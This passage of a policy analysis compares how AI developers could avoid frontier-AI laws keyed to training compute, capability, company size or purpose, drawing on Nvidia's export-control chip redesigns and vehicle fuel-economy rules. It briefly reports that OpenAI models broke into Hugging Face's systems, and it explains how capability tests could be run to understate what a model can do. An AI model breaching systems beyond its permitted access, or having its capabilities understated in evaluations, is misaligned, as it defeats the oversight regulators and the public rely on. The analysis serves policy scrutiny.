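By June 2024 the bill also covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) doubted that such a high figure made sense. It cited OpenAI's advice that a model's behaviour starts to change after about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning. It also cited a leaked estimate that GPT-4 had been trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The committee's remedy was to let a state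 agency revise both thresholds from 2027. That power never took effect because the bill was vetoed.

### Europe's presumption

The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations is lower than the American ones, and staying below it gives a developer less protection. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model falls into the strictest category, "systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above the threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. Under Article 52, the provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. It may then argue that its model is an exception.

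A provider that stops training at 9.9 × 10^24 operations avoids the presumption, but the Commission can still designate its model as one with systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data and compute, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it. The Commission does not have to show that the provider was trying to avoid anything.

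The weakness of this power is that capabilities count as high-impact only if they match those of the most advanced models, and that standard rises every year. A distilled model one generation behind might be more dangerous than any model that existed when the Act became law in 2024 and still not qualify on capabilities. SB 1047's fixed standard, by contrast, would eventually have covered models that were no longer advanced.

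The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve. It does this by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes.

The European count is also broader. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes all computation intended to improve a model before its release, such as generating synthetic data. The 2 × 10^24 operations used to generate the teacher model's answers are therefore much more likely to count in Europe than in California, though the recital does not make clear whether this holds when another firm ran the teacher. The recital does not mention the compute used to train the teacher.

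The Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which do not bind the courts, accept estimates of training compute with a margin of error of up to 30%. A provider that honestly reported 9 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself, as a rule of thumb, if it uses more than one third of the compute that went into the original. Cursor's work on Composer 2 would easily exceed that share, but a more careful pair of firms might stay below it. If the first trained a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and the second added 2.5 × 10^24, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25, but the second firm's share would be only 31% of the original. The model would be over the 10^25 threshold, yet each firm could say that the other was responsible for it. The Assembly committee's objection to SB 1047's threshold applies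 here too, since a modifier can change a model's behaviour with far less than a third of the original compute.

### Models used only in-house

The three American laws cover a frontier model whether or not its developer releases it. A large frontier developer must address the risks of using its models internally in its published safety framework, and must send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses that schedule, while in New York the regulator must agree to it. These duties therefore apply to an "incognito" teacher above 10^26 operations, but not to its student.

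European law is less clear on whether it covers models that companies keep in-house. The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in, and warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it out of scope.

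The argument for leaving such models out starts from the Act's articles. The duties apply to providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, which means supplying it for distribution or use. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. A laboratory that never supplies its teacher model to anyone has arguably not placed it on the market.

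The argument for including them relies on recital 97. The recital exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the Act covers a model whose internal use is essential to a product. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that a recital cannot override an article.

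An incognito teacher is one of the stronger cases for inclusion. If a company sells the student in Europe and could not have made it without the teacher, the teacher seems essential to the product. The company would answer that making a student is development, which Article 2 excludes. The case is weaker for a model that the company uses only to help its own researchers, because that model is further from any product, even though it might be more dangerous than the teacher.

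### The moves against the laws

In this table, "caught" means the developer would owe at least some of the law's duties. The European entries are for the same moves at a tenth of the scale, just below 10^25 operations. "Designation" means the model isn't covered on its compute count, but the Commission could still designate it as covered.

| Move | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
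| One developer trains in stages | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| A second firm does the later training | Caught above one third of the original compute, otherwise unclear | Unclear | Caught if the firms act in concert, otherwise unclear | Caught if the firms act in concert, otherwise unclear |
| Distil another firm's model | Unclear; designation | Uncaught | Uncaught | Uncaught |
| Save compute by enlarging a smaller model | Designation | Uncaught | Uncaught | Uncaught |
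| Run the model for longer per answer | Designation | Uncaught | Uncaught | Uncaught |
| Keep a model above the line in-house | Unclear | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Train abroad but serve local users | Caught | Probably caught | Caught | Probably caught |
| Sell the model to a firm that did not train it | Unclear | Unclear | Caught if the firms act in concert, otherwise unclear | Caught if the firms act in concert, otherwise unclear |
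| Move revenue to an affiliate | No revenue test | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The American laws work best against schemes that tax lawyers would recognise, such as dividing a transaction into steps or moving income between related companies. They are least effective against engineering methods such as the company's distillation, which actually reduce the number of operations.

### The nearest thing to a general rule

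The Commission's power to designate a model comes closest to a GAAR. It has the same effect and applies whatever technique the developer used. It is also simpler, because nobody has to identify an arrangement, work out what the developer would otherwise have done or prove a purpose. The drawback of this simplicity is that the Commission must assess models one at a time. A developer that deliberately stayed under the line also has the same duties after designation as one that did so by accident, so the power doesn't make deliberate avoidance riskier.

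European courts also have an unwritten principle against abuse of law. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German company exported potato products to Switzerland, claimed an EU export subsidy and brought the goods straight back. The Court of Justice held that a company that meets the formal conditions for such an advantage still loses it if the purpose of the rules was not achieved and the company created those conditions artificially to obtain the advantage. A court could try to apply this principle to a compute limit. But distillation is less artificial than exporting goods and bringing them straight back. An AI developer below the limit also isn't claiming a subsidy, as the German company was, and owes no duty.

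The EU AI Act contains a targeted anti-avoidance rule. It covers AI systems run outside the EU if people use their output inside it, which according to recital 22 is meant "to prevent the circumvention" of the Act. But the rule applies to systems, not to the models covered by the compute threshold.

In the United States, the nearest provision was in SB 1047. According to the Assembly committee's summary, courts were to disregard corporate formalities if affiliated companies had arranged their structure "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability". This is anti-avoidance language, but it determined who would pay for a violation, not which models the bill covered, and SB 53 has nothing like it. The bill's supporters relied on the courts to deal with firms that might divide up a fine-tuning run, and *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* predicted that common law standards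 would stop people from coordinating their fine-tuning to stay below the threshold. That looks optimistic, since even a doctrine that Congress had written into statute was disputed in *Liberty Global*.

New York's regulator may add reporting requirements "consistent with the underlying purpose" of the act. Like a GAAR, this power refers to the law's purpose, but it covers reporting and does not expressly extend to changing who counts as a frontier developer.

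European legislators already had a stronger rule to copy. Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on large online platforms, forbids a company to split up its services to circumvent the law's numerical thresholds. Legislators included nothing similar in the AI Act two years later. A developer's lawyers could infer, as Côté did in *Deans Knight*, that legislators probably left the gap open on purpose because they knew how to close it.

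## Which trigger is hardest to avoid: compute, capability, company size or purpose?

A trigger is the fact that brings a developer under a law's duties. The four AI laws all rely on training compute, although in Europe it only creates a presumption. Legislators could instead use a model's test results, the size of the company, or the purpose of the product. Company size is probably the hardest for a large developer to avoid, because few companies want to shrink. But a law that relied on size alone would miss small developers with dangerous models.

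### What legal theory predicts

The legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A rule costs more to write, because legislators must work out its content in advance. A standard costs more to apply, because each company, lawyer and judge has to work out what it requires. The better choice depends on how often people do what the law regulates. If a precise rule costs $10 million more to write than a standard and saves $200,000 each time someone applies it, it pays for itself after 50 uses. Drivers and police apply a speed limit millions of times, but only a handful of companies train the largest models, so Kaplow's argument favours standards for frontier AI more than for most activities.

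Good rules are also hard to write before anyone knows what they should contain. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that legislation drafted in 2023 or 2024 would have run a high risk of imposing pointless requirements and missing the most important dangers.

Avoidance complicates Kaplow's argument because it changes how often people do things. The tax scholar David Weisbach explained in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that if a rule gets a rare transaction wrong, advisers will sell that transaction until it is common. Drafters who rely only on rules must therefore cover every rare case in detail, but they can keep the rules simple if they back them with a standard, such as a general anti-avoidance rule. In AI, a developer has little reason to stop a training run 1% short of a round number unless a law sets a threshold there.

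Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan had found similar behaviour in business finance. In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), they called it "creative compliance", meaning the use of a rule's letter to defeat its spirit. They doubted that standards would end it. Companies press regulators to explain what a standard allows, and the explanations become new rules that companies can work around. HMRC's worked examples could also become rules of this kind.

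In *Rules and Principles* (2002), the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that rules give more certainty when an activity is simple, stable and involves little money, but that principles give more certainty when it is complex, changes quickly and involves large economic interests. Frontier AI meets all three of the latter conditions. Some of his evidence came from nursing homes, where Australian inspectors with about thirty broad standards agreed with each other more often than American inspectors with hundreds of detailed rules. But nursing home inspectors can see conditions for themselves, while a regulator judging a training run depends largely on the developer's own records.

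### When avoidance pays

Fleischer compared R, the regulatory cost a company saves, with T, the cost of restructuring. To compare triggers, it helps to add L, the value of any capability or business the developer gives up; p, the chance that an authority defeats the scheme; and F, the penalty. A developer whose scheme fails has to comply after all, so it keeps the saving only with probability 1 − p. Avoidance pays when:

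(1 − p)R > T + L + pF

Suppose R is $30 million, T is $6 million and L is $9 million. Under a bright-line rule alone, the scheme is lawful, so p is zero and the developer saves $30 million at a cost of $15 million. If the legislature adds an anti-avoidance clause that has a 40% chance of defeating the scheme, with a $10 million penalty if it does, the expected saving falls to $18 million and the expected cost rises to $19 million, so the developer is better off complying.

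Without the penalty, the costs would still be $15 million and avoidance would still pay. The clause would need more than a 50% chance of success to deter this developer, compared with more than 37.5% with the penalty.

The clause also costs honest developers money. Suppose another company uses 8 × 10^25 operations because a smaller model will do the job. Under a 10^26-operation limit alone, it only has to count its operations. With the clause, it might also spend $500,000 on legal advice and on recording its reasons. A 5% chance of an investigation that costs $4 million to answer adds $200,000. A 1% chance of wrongly losing, and paying both the $30 million and the penalty, adds $400,000. The total expected cost is $1.1 million.

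If there were twenty such companies for every one that avoids the limit, together they would pay $22 million to deter one scheme. That could still be worth the money if the safety duties prevent a serious accident. A legislature could reduce the cost by letting developers ask for a ruling in advance, which Britain's GAAR does not allow.

### Training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as an "initial filter" that identifies which models regulators should examine. Tests of each model's capabilities then help determine which safety measures it needs. A company that rents out chips can check a developer's compute count without learning trade secrets. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also treats compute as a filter, and adds that legislators need a way to update the threshold.

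The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she pays too little attention to what the thresholds are for. Their reply works for harmless models above the threshold, which the next stage of tests can clear, but not for dangerous models below it, which nobody examines any further.

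Heim and Koessler also think compute is hard to circumvent, because a developer that uses less of it generally gets a weaker and therefore less risky model. That makes L large, but distillation can make it small. They advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, which would have left out about three quarters of the compute used to train Cursor's Composer 2.

The policy writer Dean Ball made a more basic objection in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Compute costs money, so developers try to use less of it whether or not a law gives them another reason. By contrast, he wrote, "Firms do not in general try to become smaller." When a technique saves more money than it costs and the model is just as good, T + L is negative, and the developer would use the technique without any law. An anti-avoidance clause that depends on motive would therefore not apply.

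*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research suggesting that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer in 2027 could use about 6 × 10^24 operations to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26. Computing is also getting cheaper, so more small companies can afford to cross the threshold. In Ball's view, if legislators keep raising the threshold, smaller developers will soon reach the same capabilities while staying below it, and if they leave it alone, it will eventually cover much of the industry.

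Even how to count training compute is open to dispute. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether a developer should count compute twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and whether it should count an experiment that did not improve the model. They also ask what happens if a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. Legislators could answer each question in several ways. A developer will prefer whichever answers give the lowest total, and a regulator would have to audit the developer's training practices to check that total.

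### Tested capability

Capability test results reflect what legislators worry about more closely than compute does. Heim and Koessler agree that test results are a better guide to risk, but consider them too hard to obtain early in a model's life to serve as the first filter. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a trigger based on test results would discourage safety research, because developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities that would bring them under the law.

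A developer can also keep its scores low without falsifying anything. Suppose duties apply to any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks. A model with a 20% chance of completing each task on one attempt would complete about 59% of them given four independent attempts at each (1 − 0.8^4 ≈ 0.59). The developer could give it one attempt per task and truthfully report 20%. This costs almost nothing and leaves the model as capable as before, so both T and L are close to zero. A capability trigger that relies on the developer's own tests is therefore even easier to avoid than a compute limit.

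To prevent this, a law would have to specify how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use and how long it may spend on each task. Policy proposals often omit these details. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan that OpenAI published in June 2026 for describing preemption (federal law overriding state law) much more fully than its measurement methods and threshold definitions.

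Outside testers would help, provided the developer could not choose the most lenient one, a practice Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) calls "evaluator shopping". The framework suggests that government agencies rate evaluators for rigour and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

### Company size and research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than models. In their sample statute, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and say legislators could use spending on compute instead.

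To honestly avoid a trigger set at $1 billion of research spending, a company has to do less research. Suppose the duties cost $30 million a year and each dollar of research is worth $1.20 to the company. A company that spends $1.15 billion would have to cut $150 million to get under the line, for a net loss of $30 million, which is all it would save on the duties. A company just above $1 billion might well make the cut, but one that spends $3 billion has no reason to. With a compute trigger, even a developer far above the limit could be tempted, because it might use several times fewer operations and keep most of the model's ability.

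A company could get below the threshold more cheaply through dishonest or creative accounting. The sample statute applies to "an individual or entity" and does not mention affiliates, so a company with $1.2 billion of research could move $300 million of it to a sister company and leave both below the threshold. California's wording on affiliates would prevent this, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say elsewhere that a law could cover closely related groups. A company might also relabel research as ordinary product work. The sample definition limits this by covering work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broadly capable models, so a company could not rely only on the aim it had written down.

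Regulating the whole company also covers risks that a model-based law can miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of dozens or hundreds of small models working together, each trained with little compute. Another is a company that fails to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies. An unreleased teacher model would also be easier to cover, because the duties could extend to everything the developer does.

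The main gap is among companies that spend too little to be covered. If the company in the running example spent $90 million on its model and $400 million on research in total, it would owe no duties, whether it stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations or went ahead with 1.2 × 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept some of this risk because frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. They also want to spare start-ups and focus scarce regulators on the biggest developers. That is reasonable while only rich companies can build the most dangerous systems, but it will become less so as the cost of a given capability falls.

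### Stated purpose and actual harm

Some laws apply only to products meant for particular uses, such as education or hiring. This is the easiest trigger to avoid, because the developer chooses how to describe the product, as with the teaching product that a company presents as a general-purpose model. Legislators can respond by defining the uses broadly, but then the law covers too much. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required an impact assessment wherever an AI system's decisions could affect someone's access to a job. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a business might have needed one just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

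A developer can't relabel an actual cyberattack so easily. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Such liability makes avoiding a compute threshold less worthwhile, because the developer still has to pay for its carelessness. But it comes after the damage, and a company with $100 million in assets can't pay for $10 billion of harm. Amodei also thinks liability is not enough by itself.

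A purpose-based standard depends on the purpose of the law, not that of the product, and a developer can't change a court's view of the law's purpose by rewriting its product description. But honest developers would face the costs of uncertainty estimated above.

| Trigger | When a regulator can measure it | Cheapest way around it | Likely gaps | Likely excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before or during training | Distillation and other ways to save operations | Efficient or specialised models | Harmless large models; more small firms as computing gets cheaper |
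| Tested capability | Late in training or afterwards | Less thorough testing | Abilities that nobody tested | Capable models with good safeguards |
| Company size or research spending | Yearly, from accounts | Splitting or relabelling spending | Dangerous models from small firms | Low-risk work at large firms |
| Stated purpose of the product | Before release | A new description | Dangerous general-purpose models | Ordinary uses, if the definition is broad |
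| Actual harm | After the harm | Having too few assets to pay | Harm that nobody can trace to a model | Few cases |

### The dispute over 10^25 operations

In late 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. If his figure includes reinforcement learning, as California's count does, most of those models are not frontier models under any of the three state laws. Anthropic probably wasn't trying to avoid those laws, because it has asked Congress for a lower threshold.

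In its June framework, Anthropic proposed covering developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train, but only if they earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development each year. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually. The framework also suggests adding a capability threshold later, since the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

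A draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked in October. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, describing it as "a translation of those ideas into legislative language". David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on X that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces the start of his post, where he allowed that some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

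Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, arguing that the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations is about 100 times below the leading models, which take roughly 10^27, and that rich laboratories can afford compliance more easily than their smaller rivals (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

Under the June framework, however, a small company would be exempt no matter how much compute it used. If the bill keeps the size conditions, Sacks's objection is weak for today's start-ups. His word "eventually" is harder to dismiss. At Clark's prices, 10^25 operations cost only $7–10 million, so the compute condition would exclude few companies that earn $500 million from AI and train their own models. Anthropic would adjust the revenue figure for inflation, but AI revenues could grow much faster than inflation. Even so, a company earning $500 million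 from AI is not a struggling start-up, and the agency could recommend changes at its yearly review.

The two sides also disagree about how much compute frontier models use. By McCandlish's figure, most of the 2026 Claude models used less than ten times the proposed threshold, not a hundred times. If Congress set the threshold close to Sacks's 10^27, nearly all of them would fall below it.

A lower threshold is also harder for a large developer to avoid. The company in the running example got below 10^26 by cutting its planned compute by less than a fifth. To get below 10^25, it would have to use less than a twelfth of the compute it originally planned, a larger cut than even the generous tenfold estimate for distillation allows. But that advantage will not last if algorithms keep improving at the rate cited above, which would reduce the compute needed for a given capability tenfold in about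 two and a half years.

Anthropic's proposal covers a developer only if it meets both the compute condition and one of the size conditions, so a developer can avoid the law by staying outside either the compute condition or all of the size conditions. If Congress replaced "and" with "or", a large developer could no longer escape by using less compute, but the law would then cover the small companies that Sacks wants to protect, and moving the threshold would not remove that trade-off.

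Safety advocates criticized the draft from the opposite side. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports their view that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Mowshowitz objected that it would override state laws without setting a strong enough federal standard in return. Such preemption also matters for avoidance, because a developer subject only to federal law could concentrate on a single threshold. Cimino promised to revise the preemption language. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas.

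*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace frontier development. The speed limit would make developers wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. The speed limit would need its own trigger, because a developer could improve a model in many small steps and argue that no version was new.

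The inside evaluators could do more to prevent avoidance than any of the thresholds. They would have the same sort of access as employees, so in the running example they might have seen the company's original plan for 1.2 × 10^26 operations before the lawyers objected to it.

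## What happened when chip and car makers redesigned products around technical limits?

The AI laws are too new for anyone to know how developers will respond to them. American limits on exporting AI chips are four years old, and the chipmakers' redesigns and the government's responses are documented. Car makers have been responding to technical limits since the 1970s.

### The A800 and the H800

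The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, set the first general US limits on exports of AI chips to China on 7 October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). In August, the US government had already told Nvidia, the leading American designer of such chips, that two of its products needed a licence. Under the new limits, a chip needed a licence only if it had both a performance score of at least 4,800 and, according to Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022), a rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips.

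A chip's score is the number of operations it can perform, in trillions per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, one of those two products, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. It also exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second, so it reached both limits.

One month after the rule, Nvidia confirmed that it was selling the A800 in China. This was an A100 with its data rate cut to 400 gigabytes a second. In March 2023 it confirmed making the same change to its newer H100. The resulting H800 scored 15,832, more than three times the performance limit, but it needed no licence because its data rate was slower. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that Nvidia and other designers "legally developed chips below the control thresholds".

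The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by getting under whichever limit was easier. Slower links make it harder to train a model on many chips at once, but good engineers can work around much of the delay. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Anthropic's proposed federal threshold also combines two conditions, so it has the same weakness.

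### The 2023 limits and the H20

BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023, eleven months after Nvidia confirmed the A800, when it announced that the data rate would no longer count (BIS, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). Under the new rule, a data-centre chip needs a full licence if its "total processing performance", a more exactly defined version of the old score, is at least 4,800 (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). A chip that scores at least 1,600 also needs a licence if its performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92.

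BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a chip scores 4,900 and has an area of 800 square millimetres, for a density of about 6.1. If the maker divides the design into three, each chip scores 1,633 at the same density and still needs a licence. If it divides the design into four, each chip scores 1,225 and needs no licence. Mounting all four on one circuit board would require a licence because, as CSET explains, BIS calculates the score for the whole board. To get the same computing power without a licence, a buyer would have to connect four separate boards, so the gap is smaller but remains.

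BIS also created a buffer zone just below the main limits. A data-centre chip falls into this zone if it has a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. An exporter must notify BIS before sending such a chip to China, and BIS has 25 days to object.

Reports of Nvidia's next chip, the H20, appeared on 9 November 2023, eight days before the new rule took effect. The H20 scored 2,368, 1.3% below the buffer's 2,400. Its density was about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the rule would have covered a chip with that score. Nvidia had used the H100's design and disabled most of its computing power. Since the chip's area stayed the same, this lowered both its score and its density.

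In other respects the H20 matched or beat the H100. It exchanged data with other chips just as fast, at 900 gigabytes a second, and read its memory at 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the standard H100. A language model reads its parameters from memory for every token it generates, so memory speed often limits how fast it generates text. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for running finished models, a use that became more valuable as developers began to let models reason for longer.

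This gap existed before BIS dropped the data-rate limit. BIS had never limited memory speed, and a chip that scored 2,368 would have escaped the 2022 limits too, however fast it exchanged data. Nvidia used the gap only after BIS had closed the other ways around the limits.

One part of the 2023 rule left room for a further redesign. BIS exempted chips "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" if they scored below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, scored about 5,300, so exports to China required an expedited licence. In December 2023 Nvidia released a Chinese version, the RTX 4090 D, with 11% fewer processing cores and a score just under 4,800. The exemption depends partly on a chip's stated purpose, but BIS made it harder to exploit by looking at the chip's physical features as well as its advertising.

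### From limits to licensing decisions

The government took 17 months to respond to the H20. On 9 April 2025, it told Nvidia that the company would need a licence to sell the chip in China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered chips with the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government had restored interconnect bandwidth, which BIS dropped as a measure in 2023, and added memory bandwidth, which BIS had left out. But in July, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences.

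In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy for the H200, a chip that scores 15,832, almost seven times as much as the H20. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that BIS now considers applications to send such chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. Exporters must have the chips tested in the United States, guard against remote access and certify that American customers have enough supply. The 4,800 limit still determines which chips need a licence, but officials can approve sales of chips that exceed it.

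Smugglers, by contrast, do not need to redesign anything. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said members of the wider network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. This is evasion, which takes inspections and prosecutions to stop. A better metric would not have prevented it, because the chips were already far above the limit.

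### Subsidiaries and listed companies

The 2022 rule restricted exports to China, so a Chinese company could try to buy chips through a subsidiary in another country. BIS cited credible reports that companies were doing so. In October 2023 it began requiring a licence for any buyer, wherever it was located, if the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. CSET notes that BIS had never before used a buyer's headquarters to prevent circumvention.

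BIS then unintentionally cast doubt on this test. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips, and in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule. Some exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report on whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, without licences.

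On 31 May 2026, a year after the announcement, BIS (2026) stated in guidance that the headquarters requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity, whereas BIS maintains that the law had been the same since 2023. Any such sales were violations if BIS is right, but if the law was ambiguous, they are closer to Katz's "avoision", which nobody can classify until a court rules.

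BIS also keeps lists of foreign companies that need a licence for many American goods. A listed company could often avoid this by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. On 30 September 2025 BIS published the "affiliates rule", which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by one or more listed companies. The rule covers a company if two listed companies each own 30% of it, but not if one listed company owns 49% and an unlisted partner owns the rest. BIS did tell exporters to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign. A fixed ownership threshold still leaves room for avoidance by contract. In *Deans Knight*, Matco obtained much of the benefit of control with a right to only 35% of the votes.

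BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025, after about six weeks, so it had little time to find out how companies would respond. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the US and China. For now, a listed company can again use an unlisted subsidiary unless another restriction applies, such as the headquarters test for advanced chips. The drafting may well have been good enough for the rule to work, but the government had reasons outside export control for not applying it.

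### Renting chips instead of buying them

A company that can't buy a chip may still be able to rent time on one in another country. BIS knew about this in October 2023, when it asked the public for comments on cloud providers. CSET pointed out then that Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips, even from American providers. BIS restricted the practice 37 months later, in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

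Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to give "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. Computing power is significant if the chips' combined score exceeds 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined score of about 32 million, so a Chinese company renting a similar cluster abroad would be well over the limit.

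The drafters anticipated several ways around the rule. It counts "linked" data centres together if they share resources and balance work as a unified whole. It also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after buying the chips, even under a new owner. Providers that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The definition of "linked" depends on how the data centres work together, which makes it hard to avoid when training a model. A company could rent just under the limit at each of three unconnected sites, but it would struggle to train one large model across them. It would have less trouble running copies of a finished model at each site, because the copies don't need to communicate. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider whether regulators might count the sites together, and whether to separate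 the computing power that serves Chinese customers.

| Date | Step | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS limits performance and data rate together | |
| 7 November 2022 | Nvidia confirms the A800 | 1 month after the rule |
| 21 March 2023 | Nvidia confirms the H800 | 5 months after the rule |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS drops the data rate and adds density | 11 months after the A800 |
| 9 November 2023 | Reports of the H20 appear | 23 days after the new rule |
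| 9 April 2025 | Government requires a licence for the H20 | 17 months after the reports |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access | 37 months after asking for comments |

BIS was slow even though its procedures are unusually fast. It often puts a rule into effect before considering comments. When companies asked for more notice of new rules, BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts. A legislature that has to pass a new statute for each correction, as California's does for its definition of a frontier model, will probably be slower. Nvidia could meet a new limit by disabling part of a chip it already made. An AI developer might need even less time to adjust its training plan.

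### Cars that counted as trucks

Congress introduced fuel-economy standards for cars in 1975, and regulators set easier ones for light trucks, a category that included farm and work vehicles. Around 2000, each manufacturer's cars had to average 27.5 miles per gallon but its light trucks only 20.7. A vehicle could qualify as a light truck if removing its rear seats left a flat floor for cargo, or if it had four-wheel drive and enough ground clearance.

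Reclassifying one model could improve both of a manufacturer's fuel-economy averages. Suppose a company sells 100,000 cars that get 28.5 miles per gallon, 100,000 trucks that get 20.4, and 20,000 wagons that get 23. If the wagons count as cars, the cars average 27.4 and the trucks 20.4, and both groups fail their fuel-economy standards. (The law uses harmonic averages because they reflect the total fuel burned.) If the company alters the wagons to count as trucks, the cars average 28.5 and the trucks 20.8. Both groups now pass, although no vehicle uses less fuel.

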